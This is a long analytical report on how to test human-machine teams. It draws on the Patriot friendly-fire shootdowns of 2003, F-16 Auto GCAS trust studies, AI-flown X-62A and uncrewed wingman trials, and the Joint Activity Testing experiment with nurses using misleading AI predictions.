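The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and hit at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,500 for each enemy missile. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation, and crews trained to trust it, suited a heavy missile attack but were poorly suited to a campaign with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

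Two errors in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000, but those errors made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war. If Iraq had fired 1,000 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two errors would have been 0.2% of engagements. Warnings from the same software may therefore deserve much less trust when nearly everything in the sky is friendly than they do in a mass attack.

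Warnings of anti-radiation missiles deserved even less trust. All nine genuine targets were ballistic missiles, so the only target that US Patriot crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile during the war was the Tornado. The British inquiry found that the crews' training concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on the threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms.

### What earlier tests had found

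Hawley's 2007 report draws on Patriot test reports going back about 20 years. A series of operational tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks. Later versions did not fully correct this, and the findings did not reach operator training or unit procedures. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors, but no test checked whether they could.

Part of the reason was that Army testers treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than as part of how well the system worked. They also relied heavily on questionnaires, which cannot reveal problems that operators have not noticed. When tests did reveal human errors, officials tended to dismiss them as isolated training problems to fix later, but Hawley found that most remained unfixed.

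If a test revealed a hardware fault, the programme manager had to produce a plan to correct it before the Army would release the system. Other commands were responsible for training, and the Army's independent evaluator concluded that it had no authority to demand a plan from them. It could report a dangerous gap in training, but could not require anyone to fix or even acknowledge it.

The military also knew about weaknesses in IFF. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises and was puzzled that a lasting solution had never attracted enough support.

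Hawley is not neutral, having warned against relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, an early version of *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). Someone who predicted an accident may be too sure of its causes afterwards. But the 2007 report also blames Hawley's own profession, the Army's human factors specialists, who kept assessing Patriot as if operators still controlled it by hand. The Defense Science Board and the British inquiry independently support the main points about training and trust.

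### Supervisors trained in drills

Major General Michael Vane, the commander who requested Hawley's investigation, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that upgrades had gradually turned operators into supervisors of a machine, while the Army continued to train, select and assess them as operators. They were taught much as crews are taught to set up a launcher, by repeating a fixed sequence until they could do it quickly and correctly.

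Drills can teach a crew how to fire Patriot missiles but not when to doubt the information on the screen. Crews who performed the drills well believed they were ready for combat, and so did their commanders, because evaluations tested the same drills. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions, and its Patriot units valued quick reactions and unquestioning trust in the system. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

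Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, define "positive human control" as a decision to shoot, or not to shoot, that results from conscious problem-solving rather than from going along with the machine. Having a person press the button does not by itself meet that definition. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. The Tornado shootdown was probably one of these incidents, since the British inquiry describes the crew, not the software, as launching the missile.

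The diagnosis only partly explains the Tornado shootdown. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but it would still have had no IFF reply and no direct link to battalion headquarters, and waiting could have been fatal if the track had been a real missile. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the immediate problem was confusion about what an order would do. Better training could have addressed this, as could a display showing that the "ready" order would cause the system to fire.

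### What the Army changed

Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. The Army added oversight of firing decisions and introduced incidents like those of 2003 into training, where operators now learn to question the system's classifications. It also tried out a fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters that would take over the decision to fire from the two soldiers in the van. The centre was modelled on the command centres of Navy ships.

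The Army tested the new centre and new software in 2006. Hawley's team took part as evaluators and again saw many of the human errors of 2003. Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The test crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, and testers rewrote parts of the test to work around the crews' weaknesses. The Army's evaluation centre concluded that operators needed more preparation for the new software than existing training provided, but the request to release the software included little about these problems.

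By 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Crews in operational tests continued to make errors like those of 2003, particularly when events did not follow the script. In a later paper involving the Army Research Institute, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues found that research on supervising automation had largely neglected air and missile defence.

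British commanders recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way the IFF equipment could fail.

### The comparison with the Navy's Aegis

Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air defence system, offers a similar range of automation, up to firing without an operator's order. Kahn and colleagues argue that Navy practice favoured human judgement over the machine's, while Army practice did the reverse with similar technology. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that IFF equipment might malfunction.

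However, the same manual requires the crew to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct IFF reply does not come. A Navy crew following that rule might well have fired on the Tornado.

Navy practice did not prevent a much deadlier error in 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels and had been warned of an attack. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system worked, because Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. *Machine Failing* (2024), however, includes both the *Vincennes* and Patriot among accidents to which flaws in acquisition and software development contributed. Correct data are of little use to a crew too stressed to take them in, so it is safer to say that the crew and Aegis failed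 as a team even though the data were correct.

| Shootdown | What the system showed | What the people did |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | A false classification | Accepted it and fired |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Probably a missile that did not exist | Gave an order without realising that it would cause a launch |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Correct data about the aircraft | Misread or overlooked the data and fired |

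In December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their study, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The crew was under strain after Houthi forces in Yemen fired a volley of drones and cruise missiles earlier than expected. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many problems, some of them systemic.

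The comparison supports the limited conclusion that training, staffing and doctrine affect how people use the same kind of automation. It does not show that the Navy's approach is safer, which would require knowing how many friendly aircraft and real threats each system encountered and accounting for the difference between a ship's command team and two soldiers in a van.

### Which tests would have exposed the problem

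Testing whether Patriot could hit ballistic missiles would not have revealed the problems that led to friendly aircraft being shot down in Iraq, since Patriot performed well against ballistic missiles there. Timed drills would not have revealed these problems either, because they reward crews for firing quickly. Questionnaires would also have missed them if the operators had never seen the software make a serious mistake.

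Simply adding friendly aircraft to a test would probably not have been enough either. At the wartime rate of about one error in 20,000 sorties, a test with 1,000 friendly flights would have had only a 5% chance of producing at least one error. Testers would have needed about 61,000 flights for a 95% chance. These figures are rough, because many sorties never came near a battery and the F/A-18's loss may have begun with a false track. But with errors this rare, testers have to create the dangerous conditions deliberately.

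A test based on the Tornado case would have a friendly aircraft with failed IFF descend towards a battery that has no Mode 1 codes and only a relayed radio link to headquarters. Testing these faults one at a time could miss the danger, because headquarters might identify the aircraft over a good link, and an aircraft with working IFF would identify itself. As in any test of a first failure, the event should surprise a crew that has come to rely on the system.

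The test should also include real threats that look similar. Otherwise a crew that never fires would get a perfect score, even though in war it might lose its radar or be killed. Testers can then measure whether the crew's reliance on the software is calibrated, and compare the crew's decisions with those of the software acting alone. Testing the crew without the software is impractical, because people cannot intercept ballistic missiles manually.

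A test could have exposed the F/A-18 problem only if it included both battalion headquarters and a battery, because the misunderstanding arose between them. It would also have had to take place during the war, because commanders introduced the standby procedure only after losing the Tornado, which left them eleven days to run a test. A short simulator session with one false missile track, launchers on standby and a director who wanted to prepare but not fire might have shown what switching them to "ready" would do.

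## Collision avoidance and uncrewed wingmen in fighter aviation

Many F-16 pilots at first had too little trust in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), unlike Patriot crews, who trusted their software too much. Auto GCAS takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and gives control back to the pilot. It follows fixed rules and acts only in a non-normal condition. The US Air Force is now also flying aircraft controlled by AI, with pilots on board or in a fighter nearby, but much less is known about how well people will work with these aircraft.

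### How Auto GCAS works

The software predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash looks likely, the software first warns the pilot, according to Shapiro's Air Force magazine article *Point of Recovery*. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a 5 G climb (five times the force of gravity).

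Shapiro describes a student pilot who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 G. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds, and was less than four seconds from the ground when Auto GCAS pulled it up. The instructor, watching from another F-16, could not tell whether the student or the software had recovered the aircraft until they watched the cockpit recording. Testers of any human-AI team need a similar record of who was in control, because they may not be able to tell from the outcome alone.

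The designers gave the system three rules, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. It must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation without the system stepping in.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

The order of the rules settles conflicts between them. If avoiding the ground would require a manoeuvre beyond the aircraft's limits, the first rule forbids it. The second rule is a reason to wait until the last instant before pulling up. An earlier pull-up would leave more margin for error, but it would interrupt more pilots who were flying low on purpose.

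### Testing for failures and false alarms

Flight tests began in 2009, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page from Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA. Shapiro reports that by autumn 2010 the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) had evaluated 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. If the pull-ups were independent trials, this result would rule out a failure rate above about 0.18% with 95% confidence. They were not fully independent, because each flight included about 16 on average, but few tests of human-AI teams have nearly as many trials.

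Those pull-ups tested the third rule. To test the second, a pilot makes a low pass or a diving attack with no danger of crashing, so any automatic pull-up is a nuisance. Whether a pull-up is a nuisance depends partly on the pilot's judgement, so testers need to ask whether the pilot was already about to pull up, as well as review recordings of the flight.

Nuisance activations matter because they can lead pilots to switch the system off. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths caused by flying a working aircraft into the ground. If, hypothetically, nuisance activations led pilots to switch it off for a fifth of their flying time, and the danger was the same throughout, it would prevent only 78% of these deaths (0.98 × 0.80). If pilots kept a less sensitive version on all the time, and it prevented 90%, it would save more lives.

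### What pilots thought of it

*Distrust of Automation* (ASASI, 2021), a set of slides from a society of air safety investigators, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots despite the system's potential to save their lives. Shapiro relates that the system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of how it interpreted its accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, noticed that the data did not include hours flown, so nobody could calculate accident rates. After adding those hours, Mapes found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

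AFRL researchers studied trust both before and after the system entered service. In the earlier study, reported in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), Lyons and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on an algorithm free of nuisance activations, pull-ups that resembled what a pilot would do, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability. The resemblance matters because even a safe manoeuvre can alarm a pilot who would have flown it differently, and an alarmed pilot may fight the controls.

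After Auto-GCAS was fielded, Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed operational F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). The pilots generally trusted the system, partly because they had heard that it had saved lives. But the interviews also suggested that a display cue showing when a pull-up was near could change how pilots flew. A pilot might use the cue to judge how low to go, relying on a system meant only as a backup. Measuring how often this happens would require flight data from before and after fielding.

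### How many pilots it has saved

AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave a later count of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026). Israel is about to install the system on its F-16s. The US Navy plans to install it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

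The count comes from the system's developers, but the saves themselves are fairly convincing because an unconscious pilot seconds from the ground would almost certainly have died. According to Shapiro, the Air Force expected in 2016 that the system would save ten lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s, and the worldwide total has already passed that number. However, the count leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent, which evaluators would need to measure its success rate. To see whether accidents had become rarer, they would also need flying hours, which are missing from the data that Mapes reviewed.

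### AI pilots on the X-62A

Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed to show that AI could fly a fighter in a dogfight and that pilots could come to trust it. Its main test aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16. It flew its first AI-controlled dogfight in September 2023, and about two dozen similar flights followed by May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots.

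MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* (2026), a post on a military aviation blog, reports that the safety pilots in the cockpit never had to take over. That is good evidence that the AI flew safely in the test conditions, but the flights produced no evidence about how well a person takes over when the AI goes wrong. Safety pilots are also a poor guide to how a squadron pilot would react, because they are expert test pilots with little to do but watch for trouble.

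ACE researchers measured trust through attention. At the University of Iowa, they fitted a jet trainer with sensors to record pilots' physical responses. They also compared the time pilots spent looking outside to check what the aircraft was doing with the time they spent on a battle management task. This comparison captures behaviour, but it can show whether a pilot's reliance is calibrated only if the aircraft sometimes flies badly.

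Trust also changes with experience. Wang (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights made between 2021 and 2023 in an optionally piloted aircraft to trace how trust formed, held or declined. The review covered a much longer period than a typical experiment, but it concentrated on normal autonomous flight, so it can't show how quickly trust collapses or recovers after a serious error.

Over 21 test flights in 2022 and 2023, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of the X-62A's flight-critical code between flights. Defense News (2026) reports that Frank Kendall, who was Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025 and flew in the aircraft, recalled testers collecting data in flight, running a million simulations, adjusting the software overnight and flying again the next day. This improves an AI quickly but makes the results on pilots harder to interpret. A pilot's trust may be misplaced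 if it is based on how an earlier version behaved, and results pooled across versions would not describe any one of them.

Operators can set fixed limits for an AI that keeps changing. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) describes two test programmes that shared the X-62. In one, an AI completed 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights in April 2026, using live data from an infrared sensor. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated targets. The other programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, evaluated safety rules meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its operators. These rules resemble the first rule of Auto GCAS. Testers can check whether the aircraft stayed above a minimum altitude without understanding why the AI commanded a lower one, and the check remains valid after the AI changes, provided the rules stay the same.

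DARPA and the Air Force have since converted several ordinary F-16s for similar work. Their pilots can switch between human and AI control, according to DARPA (2026). That would make it practical to test handovers deliberately and with more pilots than a single experimental aircraft allows.

### Directing uncrewed wingmen

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that accompanies crewed fighters. The Air Force is testing two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, and eventually wants to field about 1,000 aircraft. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A launched an inert air-to-air missile in the first live-fire test of a CCA. A person kept control of the weapon's release, according to MiGFlug's *The Drones Are Coming to Red Flag* (2026).

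The Air Force calls the fighter pilot a "quarterback", who sets missions that the CCA's software carries out. Janes described an initial plan in which CCAs send sensor data to a crewed aircraft, where someone selects the targets. The CCAs then fire their own missiles while the fighter stays farther from danger. The fighter pilot has a much harder job than an X-62A safety pilot because he or she has to fly a fighter, follow the battle and notice when one of several other aircraft is doing the wrong thing.

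In *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management*, Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich (2026) asked German Air Force pilots to evaluate a mock-up of a cockpit display for managing several drones. In the example mission, each fighter was responsible for four drones. The pilots wanted the drones to fly as independently as possible to keep workload down. They preferred to give general constraints, such as keeping half the drones within a certain distance, rather than edit each flight path. The workshop recorded the pilots' preferences but did not measure their performance, and pilots who prefer high autonomy may still lose track of what the drones are doing.

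*An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, Autonomy Global's account of a panel discussion, describes a similar shift among pilots in the CCA programme. The account says that they first demanded as much information and control as possible, but after repeated practice, mostly in virtual environments, they asked for less data, which reduced their mental load. They may have learned which data they needed, or they may have stopped checking. Only a surprise failure late in training could show which.

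Kendall has reported that when pilots fought a battle together in cockpit simulators, those with collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) decisively beat those without, and lost no crewed fighters. The comparison includes a baseline, which many tests lack. But CCAs also add missiles and give the enemy more targets, so a side that has them could win even if its pilots managed them badly. To measure teamwork, testers would need to compare pilots directing the same CCAs through different displays or with different amounts of autonomy.

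It is still unclear how many CCAs one pilot can manage. In 2023, General Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, wanted pilots to learn to work with one before they tried two or more, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. As of July 2026, the Air Force had not announced any CCA participation in Red Flag, its main large-scale air combat exercise. Kendall wants CCAs to take part, but worries that the service will use early setbacks as an excuse to pull back.

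In an experiment led by AFRL's Joseph Lyons, fighter pilots worked with several simulated drones, one of which was unreliable. PsyPost reports that the unreliable drone significantly increased the pilots' workload, but their distrust of it did not spread to the other drones. This is encouraging because it suggests pilots can judge each aircraft separately, though Lyons cautioned that the result needs replication. It would be less encouraging if the drones shared software, because a fault in one would then be a good reason to doubt them all.

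In a civilian trial, the aircraft company Wisk and NASA had one supervisor manage three simulated autonomous aircraft in routine and contingency scenarios. They measured response times, task delays, situation awareness and workload, according to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*. The supervisor was on the ground and did not have to fly an aircraft at the same time. A test of collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) could use the same measures with a supervisor who is also flying.

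### Lost links and unexpected behaviour

A CCA that loses its link to the pilot can no longer receive orders or send its sensor data. Its designers have to decide beforehand whether it will continue, wait or return to base. The pilot has to remember which it will do, possibly for several aircraft at different stages of an attack. Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues call for more research on keeping communications working under jamming and spoofing.

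Public accounts of the CCA trials, as of late 2026, describe flights and weapons launches but give no workload scores or results from lost-link tests with pilots. In a useful test, testers could cut the link at the worst moments, such as just after the pilot has approved a target but before the missile launches, then ask the pilot what the CCA will do next and compare the answer with what the aircraft actually does. Other crews in the formation need the same test because they also depend on the uncrewed aircraft staying in its assigned airspace.

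A crash destroyed a YFQ-42A shortly after take-off in California in April 2026 but injured nobody. A safety review found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. A pilot in a nearby fighter could not have corrected that error in the few seconds available, so such errors have to be prevented through engineering and pre-flight checks. Human factors testing is more useful for slower failures, such as a CCA drifting out of position or following the wrong aircraft, because a pilot who notices them has time to act.

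### Why the collision system was easier to evaluate

Auto GCAS has a narrow job, an objective criterion of failure and many flights behind it. AI-flown aircraft have less of all three.

| | Auto GCAS | AI on the X-62A | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Avoid the ground | Dogfight or intercept another aircraft | Carry out varied missions for a fighter pilot |
| Failure | Hitting the ground, or pulling up needlessly | Breaking a safety limit or losing the fight | Depends on the mission, the orders and what the pilot expected |
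| The pilot's part | Fly normally and leave the system on | Watch and take over if necessary | Fly a fighter while directing other aircraft |
| Flight evidence | 1,670 test pull-ups, then service on more than 600 F-16s by 2016 | About two dozen dogfight flights by May 2024, and 27 intercepts in April 2026 | Prototype flights since August 2025 |

A CCA also faces an enemy who will study its behavior and look for ways to exploit it, whereas Auto GCAS only has to avoid the ground. Auto GCAS requires almost nothing of the pilot when it acts, so its human factors questions concern the pilot's earlier decisions about whether to leave it on and how low to fly. A CCA depends on the pilot's attention throughout the mission, so testing the aircraft alone would leave out more of what determines success than testing Auto GCAS alone would.

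### Kendall's argument for leaving decisions to the machine

At a Mitchell Institute event on 16 July 2026, Kendall argued that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, the military should "let the AI do it". *‘Let the AI do it’*, in Air Force Times, reports Kendall's reasoning that people make mistakes, that fear and fatigue make them worse, and that an AI has neither. Kendall gave the example of a rifleman on a range deciding which pop-up targets to shoot, and thought an AI could do this perfectly. Kendall was also persuaded by the flight in the X-62A, during which the AI climbed and resumed the manoeuvre whenever the aircraft dropped to its 10,000-foot limit, and judged the AI at least as good as the best pilots.

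Kendall's conditions were that the military must be confident that the AI is better, and that the AI should outperform people even at their best. Kendall also proposed using intensive simulation to check whether operators' interventions were necessary. This would be valuable because testers could record every time a person overruled the AI, and what would have happened otherwise, to see whether human control was preventing errors or adding them. Auto GCAS gives the argument some support, since the Air Force already lets this software override a pilot where the pilot is likely to fail.

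The best reply to Kendall is that nobody yet knows how to establish the confidence he requires. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed DARPA's air combat AI work, said in the same month that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform, and how far to trust it, in the confusion of war. A dogfight test doesn't show whether an AI chooses targets well, because both sides already know who the opponent is. Tests with pop-up targets on a range have the same limitation, because somebody has decided in advance which ones are hostile, which nobody could do for the Patriot crews of 2003.

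Testing is harder when errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that an AI's rate of wrong attacks was below Patriot's one in 20,000, testers would need about 60,000 realistic decisions without an error. Even a record like Auto GCAS's 1,670 flawless pull-ups would not rule out a rate more than 30 times Patriot's. Simulation could provide enough decisions, but only in situations that its designers thought to include.

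Kendall's principle also compares the AI with a person alone, but the realistic alternative is often a person working with the AI. An AI could be more accurate than pilots on average and still make errors that a pilot would catch, such as attacking an aircraft that has just identified itself over the radio. Removing the pilot would be justified only if the pilot and AI together did worse than the AI alone, in both normal and non-normal conditions.

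## Joint Activity Testing of nurses with good and misleading AI

To find out whether a pilot and an AI do better together than the AI alone, testers have to compare the two on the same cases, including cases the AI gets wrong. Joint Activity Testing is a method for doing this. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, have developed it since 2020, mainly for medicine and defence. The best evidence for the method is a 2025 civilian experiment, in which nursing students and nurses judged patients much better with accurate AI predictions and much worse with misleading ones.

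### How the method works

"Joint activity" is the engineers' term for a task to which more than one person or machine contributes. A joint activity test has four steps:

1. Choose cases and order them by difficulty, from routine to very hard.
2. Make sure that the AI does well on some cases, moderately on others and badly on a few.
3. Have people work on the cases with the AI and without it.
4. Plot the team's performance against difficulty, and report the whole curve instead of one average.

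The plots are called Joint Performance Graphs in Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page that promotes the method to industry. They cover speed as well as accuracy, because a team may stay accurate on hard cases only by slowing down. Testers look for brittleness, a collapse in performance as the cases get harder. An invented example shows how an average can hide it:

| Correct decisions | Routine cases | Moderate | Hard | Very hard | Average |
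|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 75% |
| Team B | 95% | 92% | 83% | 30% | 75% |

The teams have the same average, and Team B looks better in every test that leaves out the hardest cases.

Morey and Rayo write in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that they also designed the method to help predict how a team will respond to untested situations. Extrapolating is reasonable for Team A, which loses ten points at each step. For Team B, a straight line through the first three results would predict 78% on the very hard cases, but the true figure is 30%. Extrapolation is least reliable for brittle teams, so testers still need some cases close to the worst the team will face.

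### What the nurses did

Morey, Rayo and Woods published the nurse experiment in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* on 18 June 2025, according to TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), a notice from an Ohio State data institute. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each of them reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care as if monitoring the patients remotely. A screen displayed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results, with one of four kinds of help:

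- no AI
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- annotations that highlighted data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. A good rating was high for a patient who turned out to be an emergency and low for one who did not.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

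Nurses who saw a misleading prediction consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, and vice versa. The loss is surprising because the nurses and the algorithm seemed to have complementary strengths. Nurses working alone easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with, so they might have been expected to correct it there.

This complicates the first step of the method, because a case that is hard for the AI can be easy for people. If testers order cases on a single scale of difficulty, they may mix up the effects of over-reliance with the benefit of the AI. Over-reliance is clearest in cases that people would get right without help but the AI gets wrong, while the benefit is clearest in cases that are hard for people but the AI gets right. A test needs both kinds, along with cases that are too hard for both people and the AI, where the best response may be to ask somebody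 else.

Follow-up analyses suggested that the nurses did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. The engineers conclude that the prediction had changed how the nurses thought about the patient, and that they had neither stopped trying nor knowingly left the decision to the AI. That is plausible, but concern ratings are indirect evidence of what someone was thinking. Records of which data the nurses looked at, and for how long, would test this conclusion better.

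Asking users whether an AI helps them would have been a poor substitute for the experiment. The engineers cite a July 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster.

### What the percentages measure

The percentages compare the change in participants' concern with how well participants told emergencies from other cases when they worked without AI. They are not error rates, so a performance loss of 120% is possible.

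Suppose, as an invented example, that unaided nurses give emergency patients an average rating of 7 and stable patients an average of 4. Improvements and losses are percentages of this 3-point gap. An improvement of 60% is a shift of 1.8 points in the right direction, which would raise an emergency patient from 7 to 8.8. A loss of 100% is a shift of 3 points in the wrong direction, which would give the emergency patient a 4, the same as a typical stable patient. A loss of 120% would lower the rating to 3.4, so the nurse would worry less about the emergency patient than about a typical stable patient.

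The percentages therefore depend partly on the participants' unaided skill. If experts had a gap of 6 points, the same 3-point shift would be a loss of only 50%. A programme office should not expect its own crews to lose 96% to 120%, even if an AI misled them just as strongly.

A change in concern also does not always change what a nurse does. If nurses call a doctor at a rating of 6 or higher, a fall from 7 to 4 prevents the call, but a fall from 10 to 7 does not. An equivalent military test would record both the operator's confidence and the operator's decision, such as firing, holding fire or asking for more information.

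The published ranges describe the AI at its best and at its worst, but not how often each occurs. The break-even formula from the first section shows roughly how much that frequency matters. If every prediction were either very good (a gain of about 60%) or very misleading (a loss of about 108%), the AI would help on balance as long as fewer than about 36% of its predictions were misleading. If the harm from a misleading prediction counted ten times as heavily, the limit would be about 5%. These figures are only illustrative, because real predictions also fall between the two extremes. A joint activity test can provide the gain and loss for this calculation, but the frequency of misleading predictions has to come from another source.

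The number of cases is a more serious limitation than the number of participants. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that Rayo has high confidence in the findings partly because 462 people took part, compared with 20 to 30 in most of the laboratory's projects. Having so many participants makes the results precise for these ten patients but does much less to show that ten other patients would give the same results, especially at the extremes, where only a few of the cases can fall.

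### Why annotations did not fix the problem

In this experiment, adding annotations to the AI's prediction made no significant difference, though designers often hope that such explanations will help people notice an AI's mistakes. Nurses' performance collapsed even when the explanatory data on the screen did not support the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

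*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers an explanation based on how assertive a display is. The more assertive a machine is, the more damage it can do when it is wrong. Showing data without comment is among the least assertive things a machine can do, and highlighting part of the data is only slightly more assertive. Recommending an answer is moderately assertive, because the machine has drawn the conclusion for the user. Interrupting the user's work is more assertive than that, and taking control is the most assertive.

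Nurses who see only highlighted data still have to decide what the data mean, whereas a prediction such as "85%" gives them an answer that may influence how they read the data. Consistent with this, annotations alone helped less than predictions when the AI was right and did less harm when it was wrong. This resembles the trade-off in the earlier automation experiments between informing people and helping them choose an action.

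However, the experiment cannot show whether any prediction would have outweighed the annotations or this one did so because it was shown as a red bar. The prediction might have had less influence if the same percentage had appeared in small grey type, or if it had appeared only after the nurse recorded a first judgement. Testers could compare these versions with little extra work, because they could reuse the cases and the algorithm.

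Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that displays reveal when a machine has misread the situation, even when the machine cannot detect the error. For example, mud on a self-driving car's sensors might make a clear road look full of obstacles. If the car displayed the raw camera picture beside its interpretation, a person might notice the mistake. An air defence display could show which data led the software to classify a track as a missile, and which data were missing.

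This is one of fourteen design principles that Jalaeian and colleagues drew from a review of 120 articles. Eight practitioners tried a first version on five designs, and thirteen others then used a revised version to rate two technologies each. Their feedback made the principles easier to apply, but it did not measure whether displays that follow the principles reduce errors. Rayo says a technology that does well on such principles "probably still isn't quite ready" and needs a test with people.

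### When people and AI do better together

The nurse experiment helps to explain an earlier, broader result. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Combinations tended to outperform both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better.

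The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since improved enormously, so the result is a poor guide to how accurate a team would be today. The problem remains, however. If AI is now better than people at more tasks, there are more tasks in which a person may lower its accuracy by overruling it when it is right. This is part of Kendall's case for leaving decisions to the machine. In the nurse experiment, though, neither the nurses nor the algorithm were better in every case. Comparing their averages would show only which was better overall, while the ideal team would follow the nurse on some patients and the algorithm on others.

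Some human-AI teams do perform better than either member alone. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, cites a 2019 experiment on identifying chemical compounds with certain properties. Human chemists were right about 66% of the time, the AI about 72%, and the two together about 76%. The chemists used their intuition to guide which data the AI gathered, whereas the nurses had to decide whether to believe a finished answer. One experiment cannot establish that the chemists' way of dividing the work is generally better, but it suggests that testers should compare different ways of sharing a task before concluding that a person adds nothing.

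Evidence from real hospitals is also more encouraging. CONCERN is a different early-warning system that uses nurses' observations to identify patients who are getting worse. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that CONCERN shortened the average stay by more than half a day and reduced the risk of sepsis by 7.5%. Patients were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care. AMIA, a medical informatics association, reports a 35.6% reduction in the risk of death across two health systems.

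These are stronger grounds for adopting a tool than concern ratings from a simulation, because death counts reflect how much harm each error does. They are consistent with the nurse experiment, since a system can save many lives overall and still mislead nurses about some patients. The averages do not show how those patients fared. They also depend on how often the system was wrong in those hospitals, and that rate could be very different in war.

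### How far the results apply to military crews

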